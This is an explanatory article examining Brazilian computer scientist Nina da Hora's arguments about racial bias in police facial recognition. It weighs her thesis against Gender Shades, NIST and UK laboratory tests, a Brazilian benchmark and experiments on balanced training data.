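# Nina da Hora on racial bias in facial recognition

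## Nina da Hora's work and how facial recognition operates

Nina da Hora (in full, Ana Carolina das Neves Silva da Hora) is a Brazilian computer scientist who studies racial bias in computer vision, the branch of computing that extracts information from images. Da Hora founded and directs the Instituto da Hora, a research centre that works on digital rights from an anti-racist standpoint. Much of this work concerns facial recognition: software that compares a face in an image with stored faces to confirm or find out who the person is. Da Hora argues that it fails Black people more often than white people, and that the cause is structural racism, meaning racial disadvantage that institutions produce in their normal working whether or not anyone intends it. ("Black", or *negro*, in Brazilian statistics usually takes in two census categories, *preta* and *parda*, black and brown.)

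The question matters in practice in Brazil because police already use the software to look for people with open arrest warrants. In the state of Minas Gerais alone, it has helped the military police find and arrest more than 2,500 such people since 2025, according to *Reconhecimento facial ajuda a prender mais de 2,5 mil pessoas com mandados* (Cândido, 2026).

Da Hora studied at the Pontifical Catholic University of Rio de Janeiro (PUC-Rio) and has spent much of her time since explaining computing to people outside the field. Museu do Amanhã's biographical entry, *Ana Carolina da Hora*, lists a 2016 PyLadies project that taught women to program, a YouTube channel called Computação da Hora, and Ogunhê, a podcast about African scientists. It also lists her as a member of the Brazilian electoral court's transparency commission, which assessed the security of the voting process. Stanford CCSRE's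 *Nina Da Hora* also mentions her column in MIT Technology Review's Brazilian edition and her seat on TikTok's safety council in Brazil.

Da Hora has continued academic work at Unicamp, the State University of Campinas. The author's note to *Imagens que a máquina lê, mundos que ela apaga* (2026), da Hora's essay on how computers process images, mentions a completed master's in artificial intelligence there, a second master's under way in science and technology policy, and a book on algorithms. In A+ Alliance's first-person profile, *Nina da Hora*, da Hora says the Unicamp research explores and reduces bias in facial recognition, and the institute works with Black and Indigenous communities to promote digital rights.

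### The 2021 thesis

Da Hora developed the argument about facial recognition in *Ética em IA* (2021), an undergraduate thesis at PUC-Rio supervised by Alberto Barbosa Raposo in the department of informatics. Da Hora wanted to persuade computer scientists that algorithmic racism is a structural problem, not a technical one, by setting the history of colonialism beside the history of technology. Da Hora warns early on that the approach is ethical rather than technical and that readers should not expect objective results. The thesis was also meant to start a conversation between computer science and critical race theory, a school of legal thought that treats race as a social construction and studies how law maintains racial inequality.

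The sources fit that aim. Da Hora draws on Simone Browne's history of surveillance under slavery, on Ruha Benjamin and Safiya Noble on race and technology, on Black Brazilian thinkers such as Beatriz Nascimento and Sueli Carneiro, and on news reports. Some of the technical description relies on a 2005 handbook. Da Hora did no experiments, such as running a facial recognition system and measuring its errors, so the thesis's empirical claims are only as reliable as the studies behind them.

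Put in order, the argument goes like this:

1. Facial recognition systems make more errors on Black faces than on white ones.
2. The errors come from the data the systems learn from and from who builds the systems.
3. Both of those causes belong to a racist social structure, so better engineering alone will not remove the problem.

Da Hora relies mainly on Gender Shades, a 2018 audit of commercial software that labels faces male or female, for evidence of the gap in errors. In the thesis, da Hora attributes the gap to programs that reproduce any prejudice already in their data and to developers who do not represent the population that lives with their products. "Who is creating the rules of the codes?" da Hora asks. Da Hora bases the claim that the bias is structural on a long historical comparison, from the tracking of enslaved people, to photographic film calibrated for pale skin, to present-day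 software.

These claims require different kinds of evidence, and someone could accept one and reject the next. A test can settle whether error rates differ. Finding out why requires experiments that change the data or the camera and keep everything else constant. Whether the causes amount to structural racism depends partly on history and partly on what the term means.

The thesis is also inconsistent about technical causes. Its chapter on bias ends by saying that historical racial bias is not *only* an error of the dataset or the model, which implies that it may be partly one. The conclusion drops the "only" and makes a claim that is much harder to defend, that the problem is not computational, though it adds that people in computing should debate it too.

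In the thesis, da Hora looks for ways to mitigate the harm, such as changing who creates algorithms. Da Hora has since called for abolition. In *Frankenstein in the Pipeline* (2026), a paper for the FAccT conference on fairness in computing, da Hora argues that equal error rates would not make the technology acceptable, and that the main harm is replacing a face with a set of numbers and letting institutions act on them. Da Hora still treats the error gap as real, but this position doesn't depend on it, as the 2021 argument does.

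### Silva's definition of algorithmic racism

Da Hora takes the term "algorithmic racism" from the Brazilian researcher Tarcízio Silva. The thesis quotes a 2020 definition of the term, which covers the ways digital technologies and automation drive structural, economic, political or affective discrimination by ethnicity and race. It also includes the claims that people created these technologies within a white supremacist ideology in the West and that the technologies make discrimination harder to identify.

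Da Hora adopts this unchanged in the thesis and uses facial recognition to show how it works in practice. She says in the conclusion that facial recognition was one possible illustration of algorithmic racism, not the central question.

This broad definition makes the argument harder to test. Because it includes a claim about where the technology came from, a measured gap in error rates does not by itself establish algorithmic racism in Silva's sense. A system with identical error rates for everyone could also still qualify if police used it mostly in Black neighbourhoods.

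### From a street camera to a police alert

The thesis divides facial recognition into four stages: detecting the face, normalising it, extracting its features and matching them.

Suppose a woman walks past a security camera in Belo Horizonte, the capital of Minas Gerais. The city's cameras feed a Federal Police platform that processes the images, an arrangement that led to 16 arrests in little more than a month, as Cândido reports in *Parceria entre PF e PBH com reconhecimento facial resulta em 16 prisões* (2026). The figures below come from *Frankenstein in the Pipeline*, not from the police platform. In that paper, da Hora works through a typical system built on ArcFace, a common method of training facial recognition software.

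**Detection.** One frame from the camera holds about two million pixel values, most of them from the road, buildings and other people. The software finds the woman's face and cuts it out. It also marks landmarks, such as the eyes, nose and mouth. The ArcFace example uses five points. With video, the software may also need to track the face from one frame to the next.

**Normalisation.** She is looking slightly down and half her face is in shadow, while the stored photographs may be frontal and evenly lit. Geometric normalisation crops and warps the picture to fit the face to a standard frame. Photometric normalisation adjusts for properties such as lighting. The result is an image of 112 by 112 pixels, or 12,544 in total.

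**Feature extraction.** A convolutional neural network, which passes an image through layer after layer of learned filters, turns the small image into a list of 512 numbers called an embedding. Nobody decides what each number should stand for. During training the network adjusts its filters until two pictures of the same person give lists that lie close together and pictures of different people give lists that lie far apart. FaceNet, an influential earlier system, learned from three pictures at a time, two of one person and one of somebody else, and counted it as an error unless the matching pair was closer by a fixed margin. (Da Hora puts the compression between the aligned face and the embedding at roughly 4,000 to 1. That figure fits the whole path from street scene to embedding; from the aligned face it is nearer 25 to 1.)

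**Matching.** The software compares the woman's embedding with a stored one and produces a similarity score. ArcFace systems typically use the cosine of the angle between the two lists. For embeddings $a$ and $b$,

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

A score near 1 means the two lists point in almost the same direction, and a score near 0 means they have little in common. The score is not the probability that the two faces belong to the same person, though it is easy to mistake for one.

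The next step depends on the type of matching. Verification, or 1:1 matching, checks whether two images show the same person, as when someone unlocks a phone. It makes one comparison and returns yes or no. Identification, or 1:N matching, searches for one face among many stored faces and returns a name or "unknown". According to the thesis, the conditions usually differ as well. A phone's owner cooperates and holds the camera less than a metre away, while a person in the street is far from the camera and may not know a search is taking place.

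Police camera systems identify people by searching a watch list, which is a set of stored faces. In Brazil, the list comes from the National Justice Council's records of people with outstanding warrants, according to *Surveillance Algorithms*, a report on the country's police systems. The report calls these records the database that trains the algorithm, but it then describes capturing faces and looking for similarities, which is a search of a watch list. Training data are the images from which a system has already learned to tell faces apart. Watch lists and training data can be biased in different ways, so it matters which one a critic means.

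If the woman's best score against the list is high enough, an alert appears in a control room and officers may go to find her. The same report describes a false alert. In November 2023 Gildeane Taislane Santos, a young Black woman, was with friends at the Pré-Caju festival in Aracaju, in Brazil's north-east, when military police surrounded her and took her to a station. She had no identification on her, so her parents brought it, and a quick check showed that the system had matched her to the wrong person.

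### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

Somebody chooses the threshold, the similarity score above which a system reports a match. The thesis introduces it as a limit on the level of confidence, "that is, accuracy". This is a slip, because one measures accuracy after choosing the threshold.

A system with a threshold can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a reported match between two different people, and a false negative is a failure to match two images of the same person. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. In an invented example, 10,000 people walk past a camera in a day, and 10 of them are on the watch list.

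| Threshold | Wanted people found | Wanted people missed (false negatives) | Other people flagged (false positives) | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 9 | 1 | 100 | 92% |
| 0.60 | 8 | 2 | 20 | 71% |
| 0.70 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 29% |

Raising the threshold from 0.50 to 0.70 spares 98 people a false alert but misses four more wanted people. Da Hora argues in the 2026 paper that choosing a threshold is a policy decision about which errors are acceptable and for whom. The mathematics supports this view, because it shows how many errors of each kind a threshold produces but can't determine which threshold is correct.

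The top row may look like a terrible system, yet it flags only about 1% of the people who are not on the list. Most alerts are wrong because hardly anyone in the crowd is wanted. A long watch list makes things worse, since the software compares every passer-by with every face on it. If each comparison between two different people has a probability $p$ of producing a false match, and the comparisons are independent, the chance that a passer-by falsely matches at least one of $N$ stored faces is

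$$1 - (1 - p)^N$$

If $p$ is one in a million and the list has 10,000 faces, that comes to about 1%, the rate in the top row. An error rate that is negligible for unlocking a phone can therefore produce a hundred false alerts a day on a busy street.

The consequences of an error also depend on how the system is used. In verification, a false negative shuts out a legitimate user, which is annoying on a phone but much more serious when the system controls access to welfare. In a police search, a false negative means that officers fail to stop someone they wanted. A false positive is the error that can end in a wrongful arrest, because it gives officers a reason to stop someone they otherwise would not have stopped.

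A control-room operator or an officer on the street can still compare the two faces and disagree with the software, but this safeguard works only if they are willing to overrule the software. In the 2026 paper, da Hora recounts the case of Robert Williams, whom Detroit police held for thirty hours after a false match. When Williams told an officer that the man in the surveillance image was someone else, the officer answered, "The computer says it's you."

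The same threshold can also produce different error rates for different groups. If Black passers-by made up half the crowd in the example, and pairs of different Black people tended to score slightly higher than pairs of different white people, perhaps 15 of the 20 false alerts at 0.60 would fall on Black people. Raising the threshold would reduce the total but might not close the gap. The same system might show no gap in false negatives, or one in the opposite direction. So the claim that facial recognition errs more on Black faces must specify which error before anyone can say what it implies for arrests. Gender Shades, the thesis's main evidence for the claim, measured neither error, because software that labels a face male or female does not compare it with a stored face.

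## Error rates on darker-skinned faces: Gender Shades and later tests

Da Hora opens the thesis with Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who was then a graduate student at MIT. Buolamwini built Aspire Mirror, which used computer vision software to track a person's face, but the software did not work on her until she put on a white mask. On the MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades* project page, she adds that a lighter-skinned friend had no such trouble. She later ran her profile picture through several face analysis demos, of which two found no face and two labelled her male.

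The mask story is about detection, the first stage of the process. If a police camera failed to detect the woman's face, the software would never compare it with the watch list. Police might miss someone they wanted, but they would not get a false alert about her. The story also involves only one person. Buolamwini wanted to know whether her features were unusual or whether a larger group would get similar results, and that question led to the study da Hora relies on most.

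### What Gender Shades tested

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial products that label a face male or female. They chose Microsoft and IBM because of their size in the market. They added Face++, from a Chinese company, because earlier research had found that Western and Asian face recognition systems each did better on people from their own region.

Existing test sets were no use for comparing skin types, since lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of another. So Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, all countries that rank high for gender parity in parliament. A dermatologist gave each face a type on the Fitzpatrick scale, a six-step classification of skin. Types I to III counted as lighter (681 people) and types IV to VI as darker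 (589 people). In April and May 2017 the three products gave the wrong label to these shares of each group:

| Product | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men | All darker | All lighter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% | 12.9% | 0.7% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 16.5% | 4.7% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% | 22.4% | 3.2% |

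All three systems tested in Gender Shades had higher error rates on darker faces than on lighter ones, and the highest on darker women. But Face++ did as well on darker men as on lighter men, so its gap by skin type came almost entirely from women, which a single error rate for "Black faces" would not show.

The European parliaments tended to publish sharper portraits with less variation in pose, which could make lighter faces easier to classify. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at South Africa, whose 437 portraits were of consistent quality and included 91 lighter-skinned people. The pattern held there, and Microsoft's product mislabelled 23.8% of darker women but no one else. Photo quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap, although Buolamwini and Gebru caution that skin colour may not be the direct cause either.

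These error rates also describe the products as they stood in 2017. IBM responded to the study by announcing a new version with different training data, and Microsoft said it had already taken steps to improve accuracy.

### The 93.6% figure in the thesis

In the thesis, da Hora writes that Microsoft's software had 93.6% error in identifying Black faces. This is wrong. Da Hora took the number from a graphic on the project's website, where it appears to be the share of Microsoft's errors that fell on darker-skinned people. The counts in the paper give nearly the same number:

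$$0.129 \times 589 \approx 76 \text{ errors on darker faces}$$

$$0.007 \times 681 \approx 5 \text{ errors on lighter faces}$$

$$\frac{76}{76 + 5} \approx 94\%$$

(The published rates are rounded, which probably explains the small difference from 93.6%.)

About 94% of the mistakes were on darker faces, but the software mislabelled only about 13% of darker faces, getting some 513 of the 589 right. The thesis's figure is also odd because the software had only two labels to choose from, so guessing would be right about half the time. If software were wrong 93.6% of the time, swapping its labels would make it right 93.6% of the time.

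Even with the correction, Microsoft's error rate on darker-skinned faces, 12.9%, is about 18 times as high as its 0.7% rate on lighter-skinned faces. But the correction does change how often a reader would expect the software to misclassify a Black person's photograph.

A larger problem is that Da Hora describes the result as a failure to "detect" women and Black people in the "identification" process. Buolamwini and Gebru tested gender classification, not detection or identification. A program could label a woman male in every photograph of her and still match those photographs to one another perfectly. Buolamwini and Gebru left verification and identification to future work.

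Buolamwini and Gebru grouped faces by skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and skin colour varies within each category. Brazil's category *negro*, for example, includes *parda* people, some of whom could be classed as lighter-skinned on the Fitzpatrick scale.

Gender Shades is good evidence that commercial face analysis could work much worse for darker-skinned women even when its overall accuracy looked acceptable. It gives a reason to suspect police searches, but only tests of matching can show whether they misidentify Black people.

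### NIST's tests of face matching

The largest such test came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019) complain that people had widely cited studies of gender classification as evidence against face recognition, which those studies had not evaluated. They set out to measure the equivalent effects in matching by running 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs all came from US government files: police mugshots, immigration applications, visa applications and border crossings.

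The main result was that false positive rates often differed between groups by a factor of 10, and sometimes by more than 100. On the immigration photographs, they were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia and lowest for Eastern Europeans. On the mugshots, they were highest for American Indians and also raised for African Americans and Asians. Women had higher rates than men, though rates differed less by sex than by race. Some algorithms from Chinese developers had low false positive rates on East Asian faces, so the faces alone did not determine the ranking of groups.

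The pattern was different for false negatives, or missed matches. Their rates usually differed between groups by less than a factor of three, and on mugshots white and African American people had the lowest rates. On border photographs, which officers take quickly and in poor conditions, missed matches were generally more common for people born in Africa and the Caribbean. Grother and colleagues attribute the difference to image quality, since the mugshots were taken with a standardised set-up designed to produce good photographs of people of every race.

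Da Hora's claim that facial recognition fails Black people more often depends on the kind of error. With good photographs, many algorithms were more likely to match Black people to strangers, but algorithms were generally no more likely to fail to recognise them.

Most of these comparisons were one-to-one. Police searches are one-to-many, and the results for those were more mixed. NIST's announcement, quoted by Price (2019) in *New NIST Study Evaluates Effects of Race, Age, Sex on Face Recognition Software*, reported higher false positive rates for African American women in searches of 1.6 million FBI mugshots. But Grother and colleagues could not detect a false positive gap in some developers' highly accurate search algorithms. The most equitable algorithms were also among the most accurate, according to NIST (2019).

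The figures are now seven years old, and they describe prototypes that companies and universities submitted for testing. NIST has continued the work. Its *FRTE Demographics* has a table, last updated in March 2025, showing how both kinds of error vary by age, sex and race in one-to-one matching. For one-to-many searches, NIST also publishes how false alarms and misses vary by sex and region of birth. Someone who knows which algorithm a police force uses can start with these results, although results on NIST's photographs may not carry over to street cameras.

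### The British police search

Tests of software that police use are more directly relevant. British forces search about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database to identify people from CCTV, phone footage and similar images. They run around 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent test. The UK's national measurement institute carried out the test on the search software, which is supplied by the company Cognitec.

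The method in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) was simple. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras with some police cadets, and searched for them among about 180,000 custody images. It balanced those images, with roughly 30,000 each of Asian, Black and white women and men. In 3,513 searches the volunteer's own picture was in the database, and the software ranked it first in all but three. In another 3,914 searches it was not, so any match above the threshold was a false positive. The share of these searches that produced one depended heavily on who was in the picture:

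| Person in the picture | Threshold 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian women | 48.0% | 20.9% | 3.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Asian men | 38.6% | 15.8% | 5.3% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| White men | 8.4% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

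At a threshold of 0.80, the rates were 5.5% for Black people as a whole, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people. The rate for Black people was more than 130 times the rate for white people, but that ratio is unreliable because the margin of error on the white rate is as large as the rate itself. The large gap is still statistically significant. As in Gender Shades, errors on Black women account for most of the rate for Black people. Black men had much lower rates than Asian men at every threshold that produced errors for them, and at 0.80 their rate was close to that of white men.

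Raising the threshold to 0.90 removed every false positive, but the software then missed 13.1% of Black people who were in the database, 8.7% of white people and 2.1% of Asian people.

The Home Office summary doesn't give the threshold police used, but it says the software returned a true match in over 99% of searches at that setting. In the laboratory's results, the rate was 99.0% at a threshold of 0.80 and only 97.4% at 0.85. This suggests that police were working at about 0.80 or lower, where the gaps are large. The choice was partly deliberate. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that forces successfully lobbied to use a system they knew to be biased, after complaining that a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects.

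A false match puts at risk someone whose old custody photograph resembles a CCTV image and who ends up on a list of possible suspects. The National Physical Laboratory estimated who those people would be if searches followed the pattern of arrests in England and Wales and used a threshold of 0.70. White men made up about 69% of the arrests but 29% of the false top matches, while Black women made up about 1% of the arrests and 9% of the false top matches. A trained operator and an investigating officer are supposed to check every match before police act on it, but the laboratory did not test how well they do so.

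Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* also reports that police were using version 5.5 of Cognitec's software when the current version was 5.9, and that the company says later versions have much less bias. The Home Office has since bought an algorithm from Idemia. In the National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Idemia Facial Recognition Algorithm for Home Office* (2025), which used the same volunteers, the new software made no errors of either kind for any group across a wide range of thresholds.

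That result is strong evidence against the idea that face matching must always work worse on Black people, but the volunteers' photographs were mostly sharp and taken from close by, unlike much CCTV. Differences also returned outside the safe range. At a low threshold that produced false positives in 5% of searches overall, the rate was 9.1% for Black women and 3.8% for white men, although with so few volunteers the differences by ethnicity were not statistically significant.

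Brazil's street cameras search for passers-by in real time, unlike the British database. An earlier test by the same laboratory covered live recognition by London's Metropolitan Police. MCTD, a technology research centre at Cambridge, notes that this test found a very low false positive rate and no statistically significant variation by race, age or gender at thresholds of 0.6 or above. These thresholds can't be compared with those in Cognitec's software, because they come from a different program. A test that produces very few false positives also has little power to detect a difference between groups.

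### A Brazilian benchmark

*UFPR-PEs* (Diano, Biesseck and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test set that, unlike these earlier ones, uses Brazilian racial categories. It contains official portraits of 70,861 people who registered with Brazil's electoral court, and 547,519 frames from public videos of 5,103 politicians among them. Politicians declare their own race or colour when they register, so the researchers did not have to guess it from a photograph. The videos are compressed and often blurred, with faces turned away or partly covered, so they resemble surveillance footage more closely than parliamentary portraits do.

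The researchers tested a common network trained with ArcFace, the method in da Hora's own worked example. For each frame they asked whether the right politician's portrait came out on top, a measure called rank-1 accuracy. They split the frames into three levels of difficulty:

| Frames | Number | Rank-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 240,085 | 99.97% |
| Medium | 280,008 | 98.97% |
| Hard | 27,426 | 19.10% |

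On easy and medium frames, recognition was close to perfect for every racial group. On hard frames, it was best for white politicians, followed by Black (*preta*) and *parda* politicians, whose results were very close. It was worst for politicians in the *yellow* (East Asian) and Indigenous categories. This fits NIST's results on border photographs, where poor images were associated with more missed matches for people born in Africa and the Caribbean.

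The way the researchers sorted the frames makes the group results hard to interpret. A frame counted as hard if its similarity to the politician's own portrait was 0.30 or less, and as easy if it was 0.60 or more. The network also uses this similarity to recognise people, so the sorting could hide most of any difference between groups. It is a bit like dividing pupils by their exam marks and then comparing boys and girls within each band.

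As a hypothetical example, suppose the network recognises 99.5% of ordinary frames and 19% of hard ones, regardless of race, but 2% of white politicians' frames are hard, compared with 10% of Black politicians' frames. Accuracy would be equal within each level, but over all frames it would be about 98% for white politicians and 91% for Black politicians. Ruling out such a hidden gap would require knowing how many of each group's frames fell into each level, or sorting the frames by something independent of the network, such as blur or head angle.

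Diano and colleagues acknowledge other limits. They tested only one model, and other software might show different gaps. Electoral quotas and public funding may influence how politicians declare their race. The test also left out faces that the software failed to detect, which the researchers expect makes the gaps look smaller than they are.

The rank-1 test also does not measure the kind of error that leads to a wrongful arrest, because everyone in it has a portrait on file, whereas most passers-by are not on a watch list. The researchers also ran a version in which some people had no portrait, and found moderate differences between groups. Accuracy in that version was highest for Indigenous politicians, which is another reason not to read a stable racial ranking into the results.

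### How far da Hora's 2025 statement holds

In *Surveillance Algorithms*, da Hora says that "facial recognition has a higher error rate for Black faces" and so reinforces existing police violence. The claim is too broad if applied to all facial recognition. It was right about false positives, which matter most for a wrongful stop, in many of the algorithms NIST tested in 2019 and in a search that British police were still using in 2025. The evidence is strongest for Black women. For Black men, the British gap was small at a threshold of 0.80 and became large only at lower thresholds. Whether the claim holds for missed matches depends mostly on image quality and the threshold. The best recent software may show no gap with good photographs and a well-chosen threshold.

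It is much less clear where Brazilian police systems fall in this range. Thallita Lima, who coordinates research at the monitoring project O Panóptico, says in the same report that the lack of transparency in Bahia makes it impossible to know whether the systems there work. Street cameras do operate under some of the conditions associated with larger gaps elsewhere, such as poor light and awkward angles.

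The makeup of the watch list could also create a racial gap in false alerts. Most false matches are between people of the same group, and the British test used equal numbers of each group. Suppose a list has 7,000 Black people and 3,000 white people, and that any two strangers of the same group have a one-in-a-million chance of a false match, with none across groups. A Black passer-by then has about a 0.7% chance of a false alert and a white passer-by about 0.3%, even though the software is no more likely to confuse two Black strangers than two white ones. A laboratory test with a balanced list would not reveal this gap. Grother and colleagues advise the owners of these systems to measure accuracy with the algorithm and images they actually use, which for Brazilian police would have to include their watch list.

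## Training data, cameras and development teams

A balanced watch list would not remove a racial gap in the software itself. In the 2021 thesis, da Hora looks for the origin of such a gap in the software's training images, the history of photography and the makeup of development teams.

### How a lopsided training set could cause errors

Da Hora argues briefly in the thesis that a program will reproduce any historical prejudices already in its data. A separate technical passage covers how a convolutional network learns. Its early layers detect colours, blotches and edges, and its last layers detect whatever the task requires. Da Hora doesn't explain how this could produce a racial gap, but the mechanism is fairly simple.

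Suppose 90% of the people in a training set are white and 10% are Black. Training adjusts the network's filters to reduce the average penalty for errors, called the loss:

$$L = 0.9\,L_{\text{white}} + 0.1\,L_{\text{Black}}$$

If 90% of the training faces are white and 10% are Black, a change that lowers the loss on white faces by 0.05 and raises it on Black faces by 0.20 lowers the average loss by 0.025, so it counts as an improvement. With equal numbers of each group, the same change would raise the average by 0.075. After many such steps, the network may separate white people well but place the embeddings of different Black people close together. Photos of two different Black people then get high similarity scores, and a threshold that works for white faces produces more false positives for Black ones.

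Developers can also inherit this problem. The thesis describes transfer learning, in which a developer replaces the last layers of an existing network and trains the new ones on new images. Da Hora presents this as a way to save effort, without discussing bias. But if the early layers, which are kept, give almost the same output for two Black faces, the new layers have little information for distinguishing them, however good the new images are. The developer can retrain the early layers too, but that takes more data and computing.

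### The thesis's three kinds of bias

Da Hora describes bias as something that can come from people or from data:

- **Learned prejudice** is an unfair judgement about someone because of an irrelevant characteristic, usually membership of a group.
- **Cognitive bias** is a general weakness of human thinking. Da Hora's example is confirmation bias, the tendency to read new information as support for an existing belief.
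- **Statistical bias** is a systematic error in a dataset. Da Hora adds that a dataset can be unbiased only for a single problem, so reusing it for another one can introduce bias.

Statistical bias best describes the problem in face matching. The labels in the training data only identify the person in each picture, so a labeller's opinion of Black people can have little effect on them. Prejudice could still affect whose pictures a developer collects. Confirmation bias is more likely to matter later, when a police officer looks at an alert already expecting it to be right.

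*Vieses no Aprendizado de Máquina e suas Implicações Sociais*, by Ruback, Avila and Cantero, uses a framework that places kinds of bias at successive stages of machine learning, with facial recognition as its case. The thesis's list doesn't show when in development each bias enters. The framework is therefore more useful to someone trying to fix a system, because a bad training set and a bad threshold need different repairs.

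An experiment can partly test the thesis's claim that historical racial bias is not only an error of the dataset or the model. If the make-up of the dataset were the whole problem, a network trained on equal numbers of each group should have no racial gap.

### What remains after balancing

*Balancing Beyond Discrete Categories* (2025) reports an experiment close to this. The researchers trained a network on 28,000 people, 7,000 from each of four groups, and then trained it again after removing half the people in one group. Accuracy on test images was as follows:

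| People in the training set | White | Indian | Asian | African |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 from each group | 96.67% | 94.88% | 94.22% | 93.38% |
| Half the African people removed at random | 96.08% | 94.28% | 93.82% | 91.92% |
| Half the white people removed at random | 95.60% | 94.63% | 93.80% | 93.48% |

With equal numbers of African and white people in the training set, the error rate on African faces was about twice the rate on white faces (6.6% against 3.3%). Removing African people from the training set lowered accuracy on African faces, so representation matters. But in the last row, the network was trained on twice as many African people as white people and was still about two percentage points more accurate on white faces.

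Accuracy also depended on which people stayed in the training set. Accuracy on African faces was 89.95% when the researchers kept the 3,500 people with the lowest scores for African ethnicity, and 92.78% when they kept the 3,500 with the highest. That difference is nearly twice the effect of removing half the African people at random. A Brazilian developer could therefore include many people from the category *negro* and still leave out much of its variety.

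Other research gives more support to balancing training data, though the benefit varies. According to *LabellessFace* (2024), Wang and colleagues built a racially balanced training set, BUPT-BalancedFace, and showed that it reduced racial bias compared with conventional, skewed sets. *The Impact of Balancing Real and Synthetic Data on Accuracy and Fairness* (2024) found that a balanced set of real photographs improved fairness only marginally in some comparisons and gave lower accuracy.

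The result closest to parity comes from *SynthFaces* (2026), which trained a network on a balanced set of computer-generated faces. It measured bias by dividing the highest group error rate by the lowest, so 1 means equal error rates. The ratio was 1.011 on one balanced benchmark at a strict threshold. Across five other benchmarks it averaged 1.097, compared with 1.531 for a network trained on a rival synthetic set. This parity came with lower overall accuracy. The ratio also covered only missed matches, so it doesn't show that the network would wrongly match innocent passers-by at equal rates across groups.

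Some of the most detailed experiments on balancing training data balance it by sex, not race. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews work by researchers at the Florida Institute of Technology and the University of Notre Dame. In one experiment, Albiero and colleagues varied the share of men in training sets of equal size and tested the networks on mugshots. Accuracy on African American men was 94.79% when the training set had no men and 99.81% when it had only men, so leaving a group out clearly lowers accuracy for that group. But with an even split, accuracy was still higher for African American men (99.72%) than for African American women (98.44%).

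The same researchers trained networks on one set of photographs using three different loss functions, the formulas that define the training penalty. The gap in accuracy between African American men and women was about 21 percentage points with one function, 9 with another and 23 with the third. This gives some support to the claim in da Hora's 2026 paper that developers make consequential choices about loss functions and thresholds before they collect any data.

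These results support the thesis's cautious statement that bias is not only an error of the dataset, at least if "dataset" means the number of faces from each group. They don't support its stronger conclusion that the problem is not computational. A loss function is computational, and so are many of the other possible reasons for the remaining gap. For example, one group's photographs may be worse or less varied even when each group has the same number of people, or its test images may be harder.

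### The Shirley card, lighting and hair

Da Hora begins her historical argument about cameras with film. Kodak supplied photographic laboratories with the "Shirley card", a picture of a white woman whose skin they used as the standard for calibrating colour balance when developing film. Da Hora, who places the card in the 1990s, says that pale skin became the chemical basis of film because it suited the manufacturers' main market.

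This could be a physical cause of error, because a process set up for pale skin can lose detail in a darker face, and software can't recover detail that the picture never recorded. But digital police cameras don't use film, so the card itself could affect a search today only through old pictures, such as a scanned print in a police file or a training set.

Da Hora argues that the change from film to digital cameras was only a change of equipment, and that the dehumanisation of Black people continued. The thesis doesn't test this by measuring how digital cameras record dark skin. Its next example is Apple's iPhone X. A Chinese boy unlocked his mother's phone with his own face, and two weeks earlier a Chinese woman had reported unlocking a colleague's. Both cases are false positives in verification and have no obvious connection with colour calibration. The boy's case may also be explained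 by a family resemblance.

Digital cameras can also underexpose dark faces. In front of a bright wall, a camera may reduce the exposure and record a dark face as nearly black pixels, with few differences for a network to use. This would mainly cause missed matches, because a poor picture of a person looks less like their stored photograph. The evidence from two sets of tests is consistent with this. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* reports that a test for the US Department of Homeland Security linked darker skin with lower similarity scores between two pictures of the same person. In the NIST tests, Black people had low rates of missed matches on well-lit mugshots, but the pattern changed on hurried border photographs.

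False positives are harder to explain by skin colour. Krishnapriya and colleagues reasoned that if dark skin caused them, the strangers whom software confuses should have darker skin than other people. They ran two face matchers on pairs of mugshots of different African American men. They then compared skin tone in the highest-scoring pairs, which were most likely to become false matches, with skin tone in pairs with middling scores. Three people rated each face from I (lightest) to VI (darkest). The ratings were almost the same in both sets.

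The researchers repeated the comparison after correcting the colours against the grey background of the mugshots. In 150 pictures of one African American man or woman, most automatic ratings fell between I and III before correction because of overexposure, and between III and V afterwards. The researchers still found no clear evidence that darker skin by itself causes more false matches.

That result is good evidence against a popular explanation, but almost none of the men had skin in the two lightest categories, so the experiment could have missed an effect that appears only across a wider range of skin tones. It also used photographs taken in controlled conditions, and results may differ with a street camera at night.

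Hairstyle explains a different part of the problem. In the mugshots that Albiero and colleagues studied, the face filled between 25% and 45% of most women's images and between 45% and 70% of most men's, partly because hair covered women's ears and the sides of their faces. The researchers masked the outer parts of every image and paired each woman's picture with a man's that showed a similar area of face. Without retraining the network, they found that women's rate of missed matches then equaled men's or was slightly lower, among both African American and white people.

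Women's false positive rate remained higher, so hairstyle can't explain the most worrying result in the British police test, the high rate of false positives for Black women. Balancing men's and women's images for face height, or for the ratio of face width to height, did not close the gap either. Those experiments compared the sexes, so they leave open whether face shape contributes to differences between races.

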